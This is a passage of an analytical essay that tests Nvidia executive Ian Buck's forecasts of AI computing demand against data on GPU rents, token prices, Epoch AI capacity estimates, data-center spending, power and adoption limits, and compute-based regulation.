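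Nvidia's larger multiples are even harder to reconcile with the rents. In an illustrative example quoted in Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Aims Vera Rubin at Agentic Post-Training With Proven CoreWeave Results*, Nvidia puts the cost of a million tokens at $4.20 on Hopper and $0.12 on GB300. At anything near the lower price, a Hopper owner doing the same work could not recover the cost of the GPUs. Renters were paying half as much for an H100 as for a B200 either because they couldn't find newer GPUs or because the newer ones had much less of an advantage for their work, such as running or adjusting smaller models.

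Scarce power sharpens the conflict. Nvidia says a GB300 rack produces up to 15 times as many tokens per megawatt as the H200, a late Hopper GPU, when running DeepSeek V4 Pro. An operator with a full grid connection and enough customers would therefore lose a lot of revenue by keeping its Hopper GPUs running. The stronger Buck's case for tokens per megawatt is, the sooner such an operator should replace its old hardware. Old GPUs can keep their value while new ones are hard to get, or where power is plentiful and the work is undemanding, but they are unlikely to keep appreciating once supply catches up.

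The answer matters to lenders because many of the companies that rent out GPUs borrow to buy them. In September 2026 Nvidia was talking to insurers about loans backed by its chips and called AI infrastructure "an investable asset class" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia talks to insurers about loans backed by its AI chips*). Nvidia also supports the market with up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments, according to a tally by The Information cited in *AI* (Parekh, 2026). These include promises to buy computing capacity and to pay landlords if tenants default. Such promises help keep the companies that rent out GPUs in business, so today's rents are weaker evidence of what the hardware would be worth without Nvidia's help. Investors were still wary, and CoreWeave's bonds yielded more than 15% that October.

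## Do independent trends support his forecasts?

### Does cheaper AI need less hardware?

Nvidia's share price fell 17% on January 27, 2025, as investors reacted to how little computing DeepSeek seemed to need. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run for V3, the model from which it built R1, cost about $5.6 million. That figure excluded earlier experiments, staff and chip purchases, but it was still far below what investors expected. Jeffrey Emanuel, a former investment analyst, had just argued in *The Short Case for Nvidia Stock* (2025) that if DeepSeek could match leading models with about one forty-fifth of the computing, the industry had bought far more hardware than it needed and future demand could be well below forecasts.

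Vivek Arya raised a version of this argument in *NVIDIA at Bank of America Global Technology Conference*, asking whether DeepSeek's methods could "bend the cost curve". Buck replied, "No. Actually, opposite." He said computing had always been scarce, and that AI companies competed on how much value they could get from the computing they had. On this view, a developer who learns to do the same work with half the chips uses the other half for other work.

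Buck also argued that distillation creates work for GPUs because developers keep remaking their small models. This argument is weaker, because distilling a model uses computing once, while the smaller model saves computing on every answer. Buck gave no figures comparing the two.

Economists call the general pattern a rebound effect. William Stanley Jevons described it in 1865, when more efficient steam engines were increasing Britain's use of coal. Efficiency raises total use only if demand grows enough to outweigh the savings. If a new method halves the computing needed for each answer, total computing rises only if people ask for more than twice as many answers, or for harder ones.

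#### Prices

Estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper differ widely. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in math, science and games of skill had fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated that the cost of a given level of performance had fallen five- to tenfold a year.

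Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, studied the whole market, not just the cheapest option, by relating 21,024 posted prices to models' benchmark scores. After adjusting for quality, he found that prices per token fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with no clear fall in the last six months. The average posted price of the models on sale rose slightly. The quality-adjusted fall came entirely from new models that were more capable than older ones at similar prices. Zhu could not establish any fall in the price of a completed task, though his data on tasks were thin.

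Sellers therefore seem to have used much of their efficiency gains to offer better models at about the same price, which fits Buck's account. Roodman's figures show that customers content with older capabilities could save a lot. But Zhu used list prices, and large customers may have received growing discounts.

#### Volumes

AI use has grown faster than Zhu's measure of prices has fallen. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, reports that the number of tokens Google processes had been growing about tenfold a year. The newsletter Exponential View estimated similar growth across all providers, to about 5 billion tokens per second. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure also rose, from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending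 is increasing by 4x per year*.

Buck was right that efficiency would not reduce hardware demand in the two years after DeepSeek's release. Computing was visibly in short supply in the spring of 2026. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reported that Anthropic told subscribers they would reach their usage limits faster at peak hours, and that OpenAI began closing its video service, Sora, while use of its coding agent surged. But by late November some sellers had servers they couldn't sell, so computing is not always scarce everywhere.

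These trends don't prove that cheaper tokens caused the growth. Models also became good enough for work that they couldn't do before at any price. In *Ways to think about token pricing* (July 2026), the technology analyst Benedict Evans attributed that year's shortage to sudden success in essentially one use, software development. He noted that a trillion dollars or more of new data centers was on the way and that inference was still becoming more efficient. If no other use grows as coding did, supply could overtake demand as the sceptics predicted, but later than they expected.

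### From one task to total demand

The computing needed for inference is the product of three quantities:

total computing = tasks × tokens per task × computing per token

Buck's multiples cover only part of this formula. His 20-fold figure for reasoning measures revenue, and his hundredfold figure for agents compares a long coding job with a short chat. A forecast of total demand would also need estimates of how many tasks people will give to AI and what share will go to agents.

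Suppose that every task today is a chat and that an agent's task takes 100 times as much computing. If the number of tasks stays the same, the total depends on how many of them switch:

| Share of tasks that switch to agents | Change in computing per token | Total computing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 2 times |
| 10% | None | 11 times |
| 10% | Halved | 5.5 times |
| 100% | None | 100 times |

The number of tasks will also change. It might grow because agents can do things that chatbots can't, or shrink because one job for an agent replaces many questions to a chatbot. If an agent job uses 100 times as much computing as a chatbot question, a programmer who used to ask 20 questions to fix a bug and now gives the whole job to an agent uses five times as much computing as before.

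The formula also helps reconcile the growth in tokens with the growth in hardware. The number of tokens, which is tasks multiplied by tokens per task, rose about tenfold in a year. The computing power of the world's AI chips rose only 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the chips were about as busy as before and did the same mix of training and inference, computing per token fell to roughly a quarter. This is a rough estimate because the periods don't match exactly. Caching probably explains part of the fall, because a company may count tokens that its systems only read from the cache. Smaller models and better software probably explain much of the rest.

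### How fast capacity is growing

Epoch AI has published several growth rates for computing capacity, which are easy to confuse:

| What grew | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | Since 2024 |
| Computing power of all chips sold so far | 2.6 times | Year to mid-2026 |
| Capacity of those chips to run agents | 4.6 times | Year to mid-2026 |

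Epoch AI bases its finding that new capacity doubles every nine months on the growth in quarterly sales. The researchers estimate how many chips each company sold and multiply by each chip's speed. For Nvidia, they estimate the number sold from the company's revenue and GPU prices. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that growth was about sixfold in 2023. There are signs that it has slowed further since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a pause between generations of chips. The estimate includes no Rubin sales, because Epoch AI found that Nvidia had recorded none by the end of July.

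The estimate for agents starts from the same chip sales but uses a different measure of what a chip can do. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) combines arithmetic speed with memory and communication between chips, which both matter for long inputs. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) reports that capacity grew 4.6 times by this measure. Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 shows that the average chip became about 1.8 times better at running agents for each unit of raw computing power. This supports Buck's argument that arithmetic alone is a poor measure of hardware progress. The improvement is well short of his 30-fold claim for Vera Rubin, but it is an average over every chip sold, old and new, and predates that system.

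Neither estimate measures demand. A GPU counts the same whether it serves customers, trains a model or waits in a half-built data center.

Epoch AI compared supply with demand in May 2026. It estimated how many output tokens all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 GPUs, roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power, could produce if they ran Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model. It checked its estimates against 111 real tests. The GPUs could produce about 20 billion output tokens per second when each request had 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million when each had 128,000. Epoch expected this capacity to grow 3.4-fold each year.

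Epoch AI estimated demand from programmers by applying the heavy use reported at Apple and Meta to every software engineer who used AI daily. That gave 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second. Demand at the upper end would exceed supply if the requests were long. However, Epoch AI treated each request as a single exchange, which ignores the computation that agents save by caching between turns. It therefore probably underestimated the supply for long requests, and the shortage for agents may be less severe than it predicted.

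### What spending shows

On November 17, 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier. About 93% came from data centers, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). The company's largest customers have raised their budgets repeatedly. In February, SiliconANGLE's *Cloud earnings bring capex clarity, concern and confusion* (2026) put the year's capital spending by Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft at more than $615 billion, up about 70%. In August, Colette Kress told investors that the five largest cloud companies would spend nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027, according to the transcript of NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026).

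These sums are strong evidence that companies want chips, but weaker evidence that the chips' output is worth what it costs, because Nvidia gets paid before its customers have sold any tokens. The buyers are acting on their own forecasts, which could all be too optimistic. The same limits apply to the $1 trillion in orders through 2027 that Jensen Huang, not Buck, announced in March (Constellation Research, *Nvidia GTC 2026*, 2026).

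Much of the money also comes from investors rather than people who use AI. Kress said venture capitalists had put more than $400 billion into AI companies in the first half of 2026, and that these companies spent about 70% of that money on computing. Nvidia itself had invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI developers, which use its chips. Kress acknowledged that some people would call this "circular financing" but said Nvidia disagreed because the developers' own customers were multiplying. She expected developers that rely on Nvidia's financial support to account for roughly a quarter of its business the following year. If the developers' customers pay less than expected, Nvidia could lose both sales and the value of its investments.

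Better evidence of final value would be what customers pay for AI services after the first trial, and whether those payments cover the full cost of the computing. Cloud companies' sales have accelerated, which is encouraging for Buck's case, but some of those sales are to AI developers spending investors' money.

### The limits Buck names

Near the end of the 2025 session, Arya asked what could hold growth back, suggesting power, the pace of new products and rising construction costs. Buck pointed to how much power operators could get and how quickly large companies could turn AI models into something useful for their business.

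#### Power

AI computing now draws tens of gigawatts of power, comparable to all of New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Artificial Analysis considers power such a constraint that it ranks systems by how many agents they can run per megawatt. Operators have still been finding more power. Kress expected the smaller cloud companies that rent out Nvidia's GPUs to have 8 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, up from about 3 a year earlier.

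In August 2026 Nvidia's immediate problem was making enough hardware. Kress said customers' forecasts implied that the company's sales could double the next year, but she expected growth of only about 70% because supply was limited. Memory chips were scarce and their prices were still rising. This shortage partly supports Buck's forecasts, because AI was causing much of it, but he hadn't named memory as a limit.

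He also didn't take up Arya's suggestion that cost might become a constraint. A year later, Epoch AI found that capital spending by five large cloud companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to keep building at the same pace. Kress said leading AI developers were growing faster than their finances could support. Money may therefore limit growth even where power and customers are available.

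#### Adoption by businesses

AI adoption is uneven. Software companies took up coding agents quickly, and Kress said that nearly 20 young AI companies now had sales of more than $1 billion a year. Older industries have bought much less hardware of their own. Over 12 months, Nvidia earned $8 billion from computing on car companies' premises and $7 billion from financial services, manufacturing and health care combined. The $15 billion total is about a sixth of what Nvidia earned from data centers in one quarter. These firms also rent computing from cloud companies, so the figures understate their use of AI. Still, the figures suggest Buck was right to see adoption as a limit.

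### What this means for AI forecasts

Researchers who forecast AI progress often start with computing power, because more of it lets developers train larger models and run more experiments and agents. Romeo Dean wrote *Compute Forecast* (2025) for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over much of AI research during 2027. He predicted that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, or 2.25 times a year, and that the amount held by leading developers would grow faster, at about 3.4 times a year.

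So far these predictions have held up well. Epoch's figure of 2.6 times for the year to mid-2026 is slightly above Dean's rate. Anthropic's computing spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. But the dates in AI 2027 depend much more on how far AI speeds up research than on the number of chips, so an accurate hardware forecast does little to confirm them.

Dean's forecast is also easier to test than Buck's claims. It gives a total and a date, while Buck gives ratios between kinds of task and doesn't say how common each kind will be. Buck's ratios can also lower some forecasts. In the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) reports an upper estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon run at once, assuming they use cheap models. If each agent needs more computing than expected, Nvidia can sell more chips, but a given number of chips will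 support fewer agents.

Epoch AI has also studied whether reasoning can keep improving at its early pace. In *How far can reasoning models scale?* (2025), Josh You noted that OpenAI had used ten times as much computing to train the reasoning of o3 as it had for o1, released a few months earlier. He argued that growth this fast couldn't last, because within about a year reasoning training would use as much computing as the largest training runs. After that, it could grow only as fast as those runs, about fourfold a year, and he thought progress might slow as well.

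Developers disclose too little about training to show whether training compute slowed on schedule, but the models have kept improving. Bogaart and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks in November 2026, scoring above the existing trend for reasoning models. That fits Buck's expectation that developers would keep finding uses for more reasoning, though one model can't show how long the trend will last.

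#### Rules based on training compute

The growth of inference matters for regulation too. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that such thresholds become less reliable as developers shift computing from training to inference. A model trained with less computing than the threshold might perform as well as one above it if it reasons for much longer on each question, but the law would treat it as less risky. Its capability would depend partly on how much each user could afford to spend.

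Buck's account of agents strengthens Ord's argument, but training-compute thresholds still cover the largest models. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and training xAI's Grok 4 took about 50 times the European threshold. The gap Ord identified mainly concerns smaller models that use a lot of compute for inference. Regulators could narrow it by testing what a model can do with that much inference compute.

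Buck doesn't draw such conclusions himself. In his 2025 session with investors, he didn't say when AI would reach any particular ability, and he didn't discuss its dangers or how governments should regulate it. He mentioned governments as customers that wanted their own AI factories.
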